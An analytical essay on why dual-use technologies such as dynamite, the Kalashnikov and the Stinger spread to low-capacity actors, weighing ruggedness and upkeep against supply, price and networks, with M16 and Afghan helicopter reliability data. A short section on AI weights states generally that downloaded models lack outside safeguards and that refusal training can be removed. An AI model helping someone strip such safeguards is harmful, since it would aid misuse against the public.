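# Robustness, Low Upkeep and the Spread of Dual-Use Technology to Low-Capacity Actors

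## The claim and the rival explanations

Dual-use technology has ordinary legitimate uses, but people can also use it to do harm. Much of it stays with the governments and firms that can afford to run it, but some spreads to insurgents, criminals and lone individuals. Dynamite did so in the late nineteenth century, the Kalashnikov rifle after the Second World War, and strong encryption and small commercial drones within the past few decades. Scholars of security and innovation have long tried to explain which technologies spread this way.

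One common explanation is based on the characteristics of the tools themselves. In its strongest form, it holds that weak users end up with whatever is easy to run and hard to break, even if a better tool is available at the same price, because a superior tool that nobody in the group can repair soon becomes less useful to them than a mediocre one that keeps working. Supply, price and luck matter less. If this is right, a technology's peak performance is a poor guide to who will misuse it, and governments should worry when an unremarkable version no longer needs an expert. Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) expresses the resulting alarm when she writes that "never have so many possessed the means to be so lethal" in *Power to the People*, a history of how violent groups have taken up new inventions.

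### The terms

A low-capacity actor is a person or group, whatever their intent, with little money, training, repair capability or outside support. Capacity depends on the tool. A village football club with one second-hand mower that no member can repair has low capacity for mowing, and a gang with plenty of cash may still be unable to maintain aircraft. The kitchen knife is an everyday example of dual-use technology. The Kalashnikov fits that label only loosely, since its lawful owners are mostly armies and police forces.

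Tolerance is how well a tool keeps working when people misuse it, neglect it or run it in bad conditions. A cast-iron pan has high tolerance because it can still fry an egg after being left in the rain, once the rust is scrubbed off. Upkeep is the continuing work, parts, skill and updates a tool needs to stay useful, and a family car needs plenty. A tool can need little upkeep and still have low tolerance, though people tend to treat the two as the same. A cheap quartz watch needs only a new battery every couple of years, but one dunk in the sink can ruin it.

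Who does the upkeep turns out to matter more than how much there is. A webmail account takes an enormous amount of work to keep going, but the provider does all of it. As a result, even the least capable user can run one, and the provider can easily take it away.

A tool is best in class if it has the highest performance when people operate and support it properly, like a racing bicycle on a dry road with a mechanic following. It is good enough if it performs well enough for the user's purpose, even though better tools exist. Whether a tool is good enough depends on that purpose, so a heavy supermarket bicycle can be good enough for riding to the station every morning but not for racing.

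### Theories behind the claim

Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment begins with a distinction between closed and open innovation. In a closed period, governments pay for the important technologies and guard them with secret programmes and security clearances, as they did with nuclear weapons. In an open period, firms and tinkerers drive invention and the public can buy the results. Cronin (2020) argues in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* that the late nineteenth century was an open period and that the present is one too. Private individuals can now perform functions that once needed a well-funded and well-trained army. They perform them less competently, but "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact".

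Two reviews of *Power to the People* give slightly different versions of her list of the traits that make a technology attractive to such people. The review in Strategic Studies Quarterly lists accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and no longer cutting-edge. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, ends the list with "effective" instead, and adds that violent groups look for weapons that work in many settings, combine well with other technologies, have symbolic value and can be used in unexpected ways.

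This list gives the strong claim mixed support. Simple, transportable and concealable describe the object, but accessible and cheap describe the market around it, and a government can change both without touching the design. Neither tolerance nor upkeep appears, although both reviewers mention reliability when they discuss the Kalashnikov. "No longer cutting-edge" is ambiguous, because older technology is usually both easier to use and more plentiful. Stiles (2023), reviewing *Power to the People*, gives Cronin's reason for the trait: violent groups cannot afford to develop complex technology, so they steal, buy or repurpose what others have developed. That supports the idea that good enough beats best, but leaves the part about upkeep mostly open.

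The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly also doubts the analogy Cronin uses to extend the argument to present-day technology. The reviewer argues that dynamite is made to blast and the Kalashnikov to kill, so their violent use should have surprised nobody, and that the same reasoning doesn't easily extend to 3D printers and social media. This objection has less force against a claim about who can operate a tool than against one about what the tool is for, but it is a fair warning against generalizing from two weapons to everything else.

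The sociologist Everett Rogers, who spent decades collecting studies of how farmers, doctors and villagers take up new ideas, offers a broader theory. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) names five attributes that explain most of the difference between fast and slow adoption. Relative advantage is how much better the new thing seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is its fit with the adopter's values, experience and needs. Complexity, which slows adoption, is how hard it seems to understand and use. Trialability is the chance to try it on a small scale first. In one study of Iowa farmers, every adopter of hybrid seed corn first planted it on only part of his land. Observability is how easily others can see the results.

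Rogers defines all five attributes by how potential users perceive them, and says outright that "objective" advantage counts for less. Relative advantage compares a new tool with the "idea it supersedes", not with the best tool in the world. A militia replacing worn bolt-action rifles with automatic weapons therefore has no particular reason to ask what a special forces unit carries. On this account, a good-enough tool has a relative advantage because its users see it as better than the one it replaces.

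Rogers's five attributes of innovations do not list upkeep separately. Complexity covers it to the extent that maintenance takes skill. The rest shows up later, when adopters abandon the technology, which Rogers calls discontinuance. A study that counts only adoptions will miss this, because most of the expense and work of a demanding tool comes after adoption.

The third theory is about the adopter more than the tool. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), proposes that two requirements limit who takes up a new way of fighting. The first is financial intensity, the money and material a group must mobilise. The second is organisational capital, the doctrine, education and training that let a group change how it works. Innovations differ in how much of each they require. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his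 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, aircraft carriers require a lot of both, whereas nuclear weapons require huge sums but comparatively little reorganisation.

Suicide bombing is Horowitz's example of the reverse, and the most relevant one here because the equipment is simple and cheap. He cites a figure of about $150 per bomb. If cheap, simple equipment were enough, nearly every terrorist group should have adopted the tactic after it became famous in the early 1980s, but most never did. Horowitz took the 233 groups in a database of 823 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person, and estimated what made adoption more likely. Younger groups adopted the tactic more often, which he attributes to their having fewer settled routines and fewer members whose standing depended on the old methods. Among religiously motivated groups, the estimated probability of adoption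 was 50 to 60 per cent in a group's first five years and 15 per cent by its twenty-second year. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both long established, did not adopt it.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), reworked the analysis and concluded that the case does not support the theory. Their reasons, restated in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, begin with how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so two groups that each lasted one year, one begun in 1983 and the other in 2005, count as 23 years old and 1 year old. The variable therefore measures how recently a group started, and 18 of the 41 adopters started after the attacks of September 2001, when new groups may simply have wanted to use the tactic. More basically, Horowitz treated every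 group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how mechanised the opposing army was, as a proxy for the incentive to try something unconventional, the age effect was no longer statistically significant at conventional levels in seven of nine models. Horowitz objects that tanks and armoured carriers have little to do with the static targets such bombers usually choose. That seems a reasonable objection to the measure, but it does not justify his assumption that groups that did not adopt the tactic were unable to.

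The same problem affects the whole subject. A group's lack of a sophisticated tool is no evidence that the tool was too hard for it to run, since the group may never have wanted one or come across one. Gilli and Gilli still think that organisational limits matter in general, and have argued this about drone warfare.

### The rivals

Several other explanations give little weight to the tool's design. The simplest is mass supply, in which a state or large industry makes an enormous number of some object for its own reasons, and other people get hold of the surplus and use it because it is available. The New Republic's *How the Kalashnikov Explains Modern Business Success* quotes a 2012 paper by political scientists at the London School of Economics, which argues that military cutbacks after the Cold War released vast stocks of arms and pushed prices down.

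Price overlaps with supply but is a separate explanation, because law and transport also affect prices. Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007), a statistical study of the rifle's price in 115 countries, found that it cost more where regulation was effective and less where borders were porous. The rifles were nearly the same everywhere, so their design cannot explain those differences.

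The third rival explanation is that technology spreads through networks. Much of what a user needs is tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned by practice that written instructions do not fully convey, and it passes mainly between people who know each other. Al-Qaeda in the mid-1990s had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent operatives to Hezbollah to learn how to conduct the kind of attack it had in mind, even though al-Qaeda is Sunni and Hezbollah is Shia. Horowitz found that groups with strong ties to al-Qaeda were in turn more likely to adopt suicide attacks. Rogers reports a similar pattern for ordinary innovations, where most people rely on the opinion of someone like themselves who has already tried the innovation.

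The last rival explanation is path dependence, in which an early lead persists because switching has become expensive or difficult. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which new typists kept learning because existing typists already knew it. Small Arms Survey applies the idea to the Kalashnikov and notes a problem for the strong claim: other assault rifles are almost as simple to manage but have never approached its popularity.

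These explanations reinforce each other. A design with few and forgiving parts is cheaper to make, so more factories make it, and a tool that survives neglect stays in circulation for decades, which adds to the supply. A large supply also makes a tool easier to run. An old pick-up truck is easy to keep on the road partly because there are so many others to strip for parts, and because every town has somebody who has fixed one before. How easy a tool is to run therefore depends partly on the tool itself and partly on how many other people own one, but an observer who sees only how widely it has spread will tend to credit the tool.

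### Dynamite

Dynamite shows how this happens. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 as the first high explosive that was both stable and safe to detonate, and it tolerated handling far better than the nitroglycerine he had started from. It was also easy to get. The public could buy explosives at hardware stores or by mail, and Cronin gives an Oregon price of thirty-six cents a pound. Anarchists and other radicals adopted dynamite, and over the following decades the bombings reached 52 countries.

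The geography of dynamite bombings suggests that access to the explosive explains where they happened, although a simple, portable, stable explosive used by poor men with no military training looks like a textbook case for the strong claim. Cronin and a team of graduate students compiled databases of these attacks, and Hammes reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Dynamite was no harder to use a thousand miles from a factory, so its ease of use cannot explain this pattern, but it was harder to get.

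That inference needs some discounting. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales together, so few targets in industrial Europe would have been outside one. Stiles gives a different radius for the attacks in Europe, 200 miles, which increases the area to about 125,000 square miles. Factories also stood near mines, railways and cities, the places with strikes, police and angry workers. Without the share of the population, or of the industrial workforce, that lived inside the circles, the figure could mean that access mattered a great deal or that bombers and factories both clustered where industry was.

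Changes in access provide better evidence. European governments regulated dynamite and the United States did not. According to Hammes, bombings fell in Europe but continued in the United States until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. He counts 216 American bombings between 1867 and 1934. The comparison is not clean, since Cronin also credits police and intelligence cooperation between European states, which Stiles calls essential to her account of how the wave ended. Still, dynamite's design does not easily explain why bombings fell in one place and not the other, because the explosive was the same in both and remained as simple as before. Design probably mattered earlier, by making a high explosive that an amateur could carry at all.

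### What would tell them apart

Two comparisons would separate the explanations. The first would give the same group two tools, in similar numbers and at a similar price, one that needs technicians and spare parts and one that needs hardly any upkeep. If the strong claim is right, the group stops using the high-upkeep tool, or keeps using it only as long as an outside backer maintains it. If mass supply is what matters, the group goes on using whichever tool it has most of.

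The second comparison is between two tools that are equally easy to run, one made by the million and the other scarce. If the strong claim is right, they should spread equally, apart from chance. Mass supply and path dependence could each explain a difference, and to tell those two apart one would have to see whether users switch when the scarce tool becomes plentiful. To see the role of networks, one would instead compare groups that have the same tool and differ only in whether they know anyone experienced with it.

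Historical cases seldom allow a clean version of either comparison. For example, a state that supplies a demanding weapon usually sends instructors with it. The result also depends on the measure. Counting deliveries or first uses favours the supply explanation almost by construction, while counting the tools still working a year later can reveal the effect of upkeep. It is quite possible that supply determines who gets a tool and upkeep determines who can keep it working, in which case the two camps have been explaining different things.

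### Weights, safeguards and who runs the model

The same comparison is possible for AI models, given a few terms. The model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. A computer combines them with the user's input to generate a reply. Some developers keep the weights private, but anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Training that makes the model refuse certain requests is a safeguard inside the weights, while input and output filters and the staff who ban abusive accounts are outside them. In vendor-run use, the supplier operates and maintains the model and can cut a user off. In self-run use, the user operates it on owned or rented hardware, without the supplier's involvement. A copy of the weights does not include the outside safeguards, and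 a user with some skill can train the refusals away.

People who use open-weight models do not always run them themselves. Many use them through a hosting company that can cut off their access, and even someone who runs a model on rented hardware depends on the hardware's owner. A rifle offers both low upkeep and independence from its supplier, whereas the AI model that is easiest for a low-capacity actor to use is one that someone else maintains and can stop providing.

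## How failures and repairs decide who can use a tool

Whether a low-capacity actor can keep using a tool depends on how often the tool breaks and how long it stays broken. Engineers measure both together as availability, the share of time a tool is in working order. The measure is useful here because it combines a failure rate that depends mostly on the maker with downtime that depends mostly on the user.

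### Availability

Consider a village water pump that runs for a while, breaks down, and runs again once somebody has fixed it. Its mean time between failures is the average stretch of running between breakdowns, and its mean repair time is the average wait from breakdown to running again. After a hundred breakdowns the pump has run for a hundred times the first figure and stood idle for a hundred times the second. The hundreds cancel, which leaves:

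availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

Availability depends only on the ratio of the time between failures to the time each repair takes. A pump that fails every 10 hours and takes an hour to fix is available 91 per cent of the time, and so is one that fails every 1,000 hours and takes 100 hours to fix.

Time between failures depends largely on the tool, although rough handling shortens it, while repair time depends much more on the user. Repair time runs from when the tool stops until it works again, so it includes noticing the fault, diagnosing it, finding a part, waiting for the part or for someone who can fit it, and doing the repair. A dishwasher with a blocked filter is out of action for five minutes in a house where somebody knows about the filter, and for a week in a house where nobody does. A low-capacity actor can therefore learn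 very little from a repair time measured with a trained technician and a full stock of parts.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, Tool X does 1.5 times as much useful work per running hour as Tool Y and breaks every 100 hours, while Y breaks every 80. A specialist can repair X in 10 hours, but without one the repair takes 500 hours, about three weeks. Y's owner can repair it in 2 hours.

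With the specialist, X has an availability of 100 ÷ 110, or 0.91. Multiplying this by its output of 1.5 gives 1.36 units of useful work per calendar hour. Y has an availability of 80 ÷ 82, or 0.98, and since its output is the unit of measurement, it also scores 0.98. X is therefore the better choice. Without the specialist, the tools themselves are the same, but X's availability drops to 100 ÷ 600, or 0.17, which gives a score of 0.25. Y still scores 0.98, so it now does almost four times as much useful work as X.

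The ranking of X and Y reverses at a repair time of about 54 hours, where 150 ÷ (100 + repair time) equals 0.976. X is the better choice for a group that can repair it in two days, and Y is better for a group that needs three. Better engineering would not easily change the result for an owner with no specialist, because X would have to run for about 930 hours between failures, or be nearly six times as effective as Y, just to match it.

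The example depends on long use, because repair hardly matters in a single ten-hour job. If breakdowns occur at random and at a constant rate, X has a 90 per cent chance of running for ten hours without one and Y has 88 per cent, and X does 50 per cent more work in that time. A group planning one operation can therefore sensibly pick the demanding tool, but an insurgency that expects to fight for years has good reason not to.

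Mass supply helps partly by shortening the effective repair time. The owner of a crate of Ys doesn't need to repair a broken one on the spot, because picking up another takes seconds. Spares also help with X, but each unsupported X is out of action five-sixths of the time, so an owner needs six to have an average of one running.

### The M16 and its malfunctions

Rifles offer some of the best data on how upkeep affects a weapon, largely because of a scandal over the M16. American troops in Vietnam complained in the mid-1960s that their new M16s jammed in combat. In May 1967 the House Armed Services Committee set up a subcommittee to investigate, and the Army's chief of staff ordered an internal review that November. According to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), the review was to cover fouling, the cartridge propellant, and training, with particular emphasis on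 how soldiers learned to maintain the rifle and on armourers, who repair a unit's weapons. Most of these topics concern upkeep more than the rifle's peak performance.

The Army had known for years that the M16 and its ammunition were unreliable when used together. In the U.S. Army Combat Developments Command's *Rifle Evaluation Study* (1962), Lieutenant General John Daley compared the AR-15, later renamed the M16, with the Army's existing rifle, the heavier M14. He preferred the AR-15, mainly because it was lighter, but would not make it standard without an urgent programme to fix this problem.

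In July 1968 an Army study group compiled data on the M16 rifle's reliability from five settings and got very different results in each (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968, *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation*).

| Setting | Rounds fired per malfunction |
|---|---|
| Acceptance tests at the factory | 1,922 |
| Endurance tests of rifles that had passed | 3,040 |
| Troop training at three US posts | 2,293 |
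| Field trials in Panama, January 1968 | 296 |
| Reports from South-East Asia | 12,400 |

The Panama trials came closest to measuring tolerance. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group ran them in conditions as similar as possible to those in South Vietnam, and testers fired about 5,700 rounds from each rifle in salt spray and sand, swamp, rain forest and dusty upland. The rifles, which then used 20-round magazines, malfunctioned about once every 15 magazines in Panama and once every 115 in training.

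Propellant contributed to the malfunctions as well as climate. Rifles firing the kind called IMR averaged 208 rounds per malfunction, against 512 for those firing the kind called ball. Propellant affects how fast a rifle cycles, and a rifle that cycles too slowly or too quickly jams more often. The rifle's buffer, which cushions the recoiling bolt, may also have suited ball propellant better. But even with ball propellant, the rifles malfunctioned more than four times as often in Panama as in training, so the conditions there probably caused many of the malfunctions.

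The figure from South-East Asia is out of line with the others, since it would mean that the rifle was more than five times as reliable in war as on American training grounds. Bruno and colleagues warned that it rested on the "questionable assumption" that troops had reported every malfunction, and thought it likely that some had gone unreported. A soldier who clears a jam under fire has no obvious reason to report it afterwards. Underreporting probably also affects most second-hand claims about how reliable a weapon is when irregular forces use it.

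Cleaning made a large difference, though the evidence for this is limited. At Fort Polk in Louisiana, one of the three training posts, trainees fired 350,023 rounds and recorded 118 malfunctions, and the study blamed inadequate cleaning for 92 of them, or 78 per cent. Had better cleaning prevented all 92, the Fort Polk rifles would have gone about 13,500 rounds between malfunctions instead of about 3,000. Users therefore affect the time between failures as well as the repair time, so the formula separates the maker's role from the user's less neatly than it first seems to. But cleaning and lubricating the rifles also raised their rate of fire by about 74 rounds a minute, which made some kinds of malfunction more likely, and the researchers did not have enough data to recommend a cleaning schedule.

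A manufacturer can do some of the user's upkeep in advance, for example by chrome-plating a rifle's chamber to protect it from corrosion. The Fort Polk rifles apparently lacked the plated chambers that later M16s had. In a separate test, unplated rifles became pitted after immersion in salt water and hot, humid storage, while plated ones resisted pitting. In Panama, the environment appeared to affect the malfunction rate of only the unplated rifles. However, plated rifles more often failed to eject the spent cartridge case.

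Of the 3,627 malfunctions that the study group sorted by seriousness, the shooter could clear 80 per cent immediately and another 17 per cent in the field with the aids normally at hand. Only 99, fewer than 3 per cent, needed an armourer with tools or parts. A rifle that jams every 296 rounds therefore still has very high availability, because the user can make nearly every repair quickly.

Availability is a poor measure for a firefight, however, because a delay of a few seconds can be fatal. It also does not show that malfunctions cluster. An M16 firing ball propellant in Panama had an 89 per cent chance of firing 100 rounds before its first malfunction, but only a 68 per cent chance of firing another 100 before its second.

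Despite all this, Bruno and colleagues concluded that the M16 was "a reliable system" and roughly the equal of the M14. It did better than the M14 early in its life and was slightly more sensitive to its surroundings and to maintenance. I read that as a fair verdict on the rifle of 1968, 

which by then had a redesigned buffer and in some cases a plated chamber. It leaves open how badly the rifles of 1966 had behaved.

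In 1962 U.S. Army Combat Developments Command judged the AK-47 "basically a submachine gun", inferior to the American rifles in effective range, in the lethality of its ammunition and in "other desired rifle characteristics". Daley wanted a rifle that could hit targets at up to 400 metres, which explains the first two complaints. Reliability and durability were at the top of his list of requirements, and he complained about the AR-15's reliability but not specifically about the Kalashnikov's, which is at most weak evidence in the Soviet rifle's favour. The 1968 study compared the M16 with the M14, not the AK-47, so neither document is good evidence for the popular belief that a Kalashnikov keeps firing where an M16 jams, though that belief may be true.

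### Two helicopters in one air force

The rifle trials compare conditions more than users. The case of the Afghan air force comes closer to separating the effects of upkeep from those of supply, because it flew two types of transport helicopter, one that its own mechanics could maintain and one that they could not. Most of the figures come from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which the US Congress created to track spending there.

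Afghan crews already knew the Soviet-designed Mi-17, and in 2017 the NATO command that trained them expected them to be able to maintain it on their own by 2019. But the United States was already replacing it with the more complex American UH-60 Black Hawk. According to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*, the training command cited Russia's annexation of Crimea and the difficulty of getting Russian spare parts as reasons for the switch. The switch delayed expected Afghan self-sufficiency until at least 2030.

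SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit first completed in classified form in 2021, reports that Afghans did 95 per cent of the maintenance on the Mi-17 as of March 2020. They did far less on the Black Hawk. The audit states in one place that contractors did all the Black Hawk maintenance, although 152 Afghans held posts for it on paper, and in another that Afghans did "30 percent or less". Both statements can be true, because the second figure is an upper limit for four types of aircraft together. Commanders of the special operations wing expected their Mi-17 mechanics to need about six years to switch to the Black Hawk.

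The United States then withdrew most of the contractors. Excluding those who worked on the Mi-17, SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2021) counted 409 contract mechanics in April 2021 and 101 in June. The number working on Black Hawks fell from 198 to 56. The Afghan air force had 90 per cent of the basic-level Black Hawk mechanics it needed and none at the two higher levels, whereas it had several times the required number of Mi-17 mechanics at every level. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were grounded within months, which roughly matches the June figure.

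If readiness stands in for availability, the availability formula roughly implies that the ratio of repair time to time between failures rose about fivefold as readiness fell from 77 to 39 per cent. Slower repair was only part of the cause, because breakdowns and battle damage must have increased too. The Taliban were on the offensive, and every type of aircraft was flying at least 25 per cent beyond its recommended maintenance intervals.

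The AC-208, a small armed aeroplane, had enough qualified Afghan mechanics at all three levels, yet its readiness fell from 93 to 63 per cent in the same month. By the same calculation, its repair burden rose nearly eightfold, a larger increase than the Black Hawk's. The fleet had only ten aircraft, so the drop amounts to about three, but it suggests that certified mechanics were not enough when parts, supervision and time all ran short at once.

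The Mi-17 also depended partly on contractors. It was one of the three types that met their readiness targets for the quarter, but 66 contractors were still working on it in June. Of the 56 in the inventory, 24 were outside Afghanistan for long-term maintenance, compared with 12 of the 45 Black Hawks. Afghan mechanics could do the routine work, but the heavy overhauls happened abroad. In January 2021 the training command had warned that without contractors none of the air force's aircraft, including the Mi-17, could stay effective in combat for more than a few months.

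The comparison best supports the claim that repair time depends on the user. It is weaker evidence that a simpler design does better, because the Afghans had years of experience with the Mi-17 and almost none with the Black Hawk. An air force trained on Black Hawks might have struggled with the Mi-17. Contractor support may also have held Afghan mechanics back. SIGAR quotes the training command's observation that once contractors began to leave, Afghans took responsibility for equipment accounts and attended work and classes more often, which delayed the predicted collapse in availability.

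Dependence on foreign contractors also let outsiders influence whether the helicopters flew. The February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban, to which the Afghan government was not a party, provided for the withdrawal of contractors and trainers as well as troops. The Pentagon noted that American forces also rely on contractors to maintain aircraft. SIGAR called this a faulty comparison because the American military relies on American contractors, while the Afghans relied on foreign ones. Outside maintenance made the Black Hawk usable, but it also created a control point, where someone else could stop its use without destroying any helicopters.

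### Batteries and other things that run out

Some upkeep consists of replacing what the tool uses up. The usual example is the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on an aircraft's heat. In the 1980s the United States gave about 2,000 to Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and many were still unused when the Soviets left. According to a common claim, the leftover missiles became useless once their batteries died.

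The military news site StrategyPage (2010) reports that the Stingers' batteries had died and their rocket propellant had gone bad, and that nobody could improvise a replacement battery because the battery unit also contains the cooling elements that the missile's heat seeker needs. StrategyPage's *Stinger Evolves Into A Winner* (2022) reports that the batteries last ten years at most and that the Taliban never used a Stinger that was two decades old.

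There is evidence against the strong version of this claim. StrategyPage (2002) itself quotes reports that the CIA put new batteries into missiles it had bought back from Afghans and found that some still worked. If so, the propellant and seeker in those missiles had outlasted the battery. In October 2001, analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s* thought the batteries easy to replace and expected many of the missiles to last beyond their official shelf life. The US Army has since shown that ageing Stingers are worth repairing. Jackson (2017), in *Stinger maintenance work to increase service life, reliability*, describes a programme at an ammunition plant in Oklahoma to extend the life of 2,594 missiles by replacing selected components.

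These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different people replacing the batteries. The CIA and an Army depot could get the right part, but a Taliban commander with old missiles probably could not, unless a sympathetic government supplied him. The lack of confirmed Taliban firings doesn't settle whether the Taliban could replace the batteries, because the CIA had bought some of the missiles back, others may have been lost or badly stored, and American aircraft carried decoys against them.

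A large stockpile helps with breakdowns but gives little protection against expiry. Breakdowns happen at different times, so an owner with many copies can usually find one that works, whereas batteries made in the same few years die in the same few years. The supplier of the only suitable battery therefore has some control over missiles it handed over long ago, but only once the original batteries expire. For most of a decade after delivery, a Stinger's owner needed nothing from Washington, which helps to explain why the CIA spent money buying the missiles back instead of waiting.

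Even a rifle needs a supply of cartridges. SIGAR reports that the United States delivered more than 11 million 7.62 mm rounds to the Afghan police in three months of 2021, at 75 cents each. Many countries make this kind of ammunition and it keeps for a long time, so no single supplier can easily cut off its users. Distribution can still fail, however. When the Afghan air force's helicopters stopped flying that summer, soldiers at isolated bases ran out of ammunition for rifles that still worked.

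## Why the Kalashnikov rifle spread

The Kalashnikov is by far the most numerous rifle. Jenzen-Jones, in *Global Development and Production of Self-loading Service Rifles*, estimated that factories had made at least 76 million by 2015, counting copies and derivatives. That is more than 40 per cent of all self-loading military rifles ever made. The Kalashnikov is simple and hard to break, and it is the standard example of a weapon that spread for those reasons, but they are only one possible explanation. The Soviet Union also gave the rifle to allies and let them copy it for free, and planned economies made it for decades without having to find a buyer for each one.

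### What makes it tolerant, and what that costs

In a rifle of this type, some of the gas that drives the bullet escapes through a hole in the barrel and pushes back a piston. The piston moves a part called the bolt carrier, which opens the breech and throws out the empty case. A spring then pushes these parts forward again, loading a new cartridge. Dirt, carbon and rust slow this cycle, and the rifle jams when the moving parts no longer have enough energy to complete it.

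The Kalashnikov's designers made the rifle tolerate dirt mostly by giving it heavy moving parts. For the last round of trials in a secret Soviet contest that opened in late 1945, the team around Mikhail Kalashnikov, a senior sergeant, joined the bolt carrier and the piston into one massive component. The journalist C. J. Chivers writes in a HistoryNet article adapted from his book *The Gun* that the extra mass gives the mechanism enough energy to push through dirt and accumulated carbon. The change also made the rifle easier to take apart and clean. The team also replaced the old safety catch with a sheet-metal switch that shields the area around the chamber from sand and dust. Team members later disagreed about who had thought of what, and Kalashnikov's assistant, Aleksandr Zaitsev, wrote that the redesign had been his own idea.

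The Kalashnikov's heavy parts and cover make failures less frequent, and its simple disassembly makes repairs faster. According to the Small Arms Survey, its designers had in mind Soviet soldiers wearing gloves in arctic cold, which probably helps explain why people with almost no training can also handle the rifle.

The Kalashnikov is less accurate than similar weapons, has a shorter range and is less safe for its user. The Register's *AK47* (2007), a sceptical history of the rifle's reputation, gives its useful range as 200 to 300 metres, although the original sights go up to 800. It also criticises the safety switch as stiff and noisy. The same piece of metal keeps dirt out of the rifle, so the design that helps it tolerate dirt also makes the safety harder to use. These weaknesses did not worry Soviet planners much, because they expected their conscripts to shoot badly, and a rifle that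 could hit targets at 500 metres would have been wasted on them.

Western special forces can have nearly any weapon they like, and they most often choose versions of the M16. They also have armourers, spare parts and time to clean their rifles. Their choice fits the idea that users prefer the best-performing weapon when someone else maintains it, but it is weak evidence of what a militia would choose, since hardly any militia has had the same options.

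### Chivers's case for supply

Chivers accepts that the rifle is rugged but argues that its practical merits "do not explain its proliferation". He attributes its spread to a series of political decisions, nearly all made before any insurgents had a say.

When Stalin died in 1953, a single plant in the Urals was making the AK-47. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, began supplying weapons to governments he wanted as friends and to anyone willing to harass the West, and he raised production as demand grew. In 1955 the Soviet Union and its satellites formed the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance under one command. A secret memorandum that autumn directed its commanders to supply their forces in line with accepted systems of armaments, which in practice meant Soviet patterns. Bulgaria, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania all acquired subsidised plants for Kalashnikovs and their ammunition.

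Supplying China was a separate and more urgent project. In 1951 the Soviet army agreed to provide the specifications for eight types of weapon, but it held back the AK-47, which was still in its early production runs. In 1956 Factory 626, in the town of Beian, began making the Type 56, the first Chinese version of the rifle. The countries with the world's two largest armies were now both producing it. North Korea received the technology by 1958, and Soviet aid later equipped a plant in Egypt.

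According to The Register, Moscow gave friendly countries the Kalashnikov's full technical and manufacturing specifications without asking for fees or licences. The Russian manufacturer patented the rifle only in 1997, too late to prevent widespread unlicensed production. Jenzen-Jones cites an estimate that about half of the AK-type rifles produced by 2009 were unlicensed, and Russia makes only 10 to 12 per cent of the million or so made worldwide each year. Western makers controlled their designs more tightly. For example, the American government may use Colt's technical drawings for the M16 only for rifles and parts manufactured in the United States and its territories.

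Overproduction then spread the rifle further. Central planners set output by national goals and built far more automatic rifles than their own soldiers and police could use. The surplus went into state stores, and some of it ended up in other hands. In one of Chivers's examples, Idi Amin hoarded Kalashnikovs in Uganda until the government lost control of the storehouses, and the rifles went to warlords, criminals and the rebel leader Joseph Kony. More recently, the United States bought Kalashnikovs by the tens of thousands for its allies in Afghanistan and Iraq and lost track of many of them.

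The order of events gives Chivers a strong case against ruggedness as the cause of the rifle's spread. Alliance politics decided which governments got it, and a guerrilla who took one from a looted armoury in the 1980s was not comparing it with other weapons. His case against portability and ease of use is much weaker, because he relies heavily on design to explain how automatic fire passed from states to individuals. The AK-47 needed no crew, mule or truck, a teenager could carry a few hundred rounds for it, and it fitted under a blanket. Earlier machine guns had none of these advantages, and no amount of subsidy would have made them a weapon for one person on foot.

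### Would any Soviet rifle have done?

The Register suggests that whatever rifle the Soviets had picked in 1947 would probably have become nearly universal because of its early lead. For about twenty years, the Kalashnikov was the only mass-produced true assault rifle, meaning a light automatic rifle with a medium-power cartridge. The Americans had pushed NATO into adopting a full-power cartridge, and the rifles that fired it were longer, heavier and more expensive.

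The Small Arms Survey attributes the Kalashnikov's ubiquity "in large part" to its simplicity, but this is hard to reconcile with its remark that equally manageable rifles never caught on. That comparison rests on expert judgement, because the Survey gives no measure of simplicity. Its alternative explanation is that the Kalashnikov gained an early lead because it was free of copyright and because the Soviet Union distributed large caches to friendly regimes and rebels before competitors arrived.

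More than 90 countries adopted the Belgian FAL, one of NATO's full-power rifles, and its maker, FN Herstal, helped at least 15 manufacturers produce copies or minor variants. Kalashnikovs were in the arsenals of more than 80 countries in 2003. The two counts measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the FAL reached about as many governments as the Kalashnikov. Yet Jenzen-Jones puts total FAL production at about 5.5 million, one-fourteenth of the Kalashnikov figure. The German G3 reached 8 million and the M16 family 13 million. The Kalashnikov's lead is therefore mainly in volume, as we would expect from subsidised overproduction. Free designs also do not seem to have been enough by themselves to make a rifle spread. In 1951 FN Herstal offered the United States the right to make the FAL at no cost, and the Army turned it down.

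The AK-74, which the Soviet army adopted in 1974, is an even better comparison because it is a Kalashnikov with a smaller cartridge and the same basic mechanism. If tolerance drove the older rifle's spread, the AK-74 should have done about as well. According to The Register, it never became as common worldwide, and its ammunition never became as widely available. This is close to a test of two tools that are equally easy to run but not equally plentiful, and the more plentiful one spread further. The test is imperfect because millions of older Kalashnikovs were already in circulation when the AK-74 arrived, and any new rifle would have struggled to compete with them.

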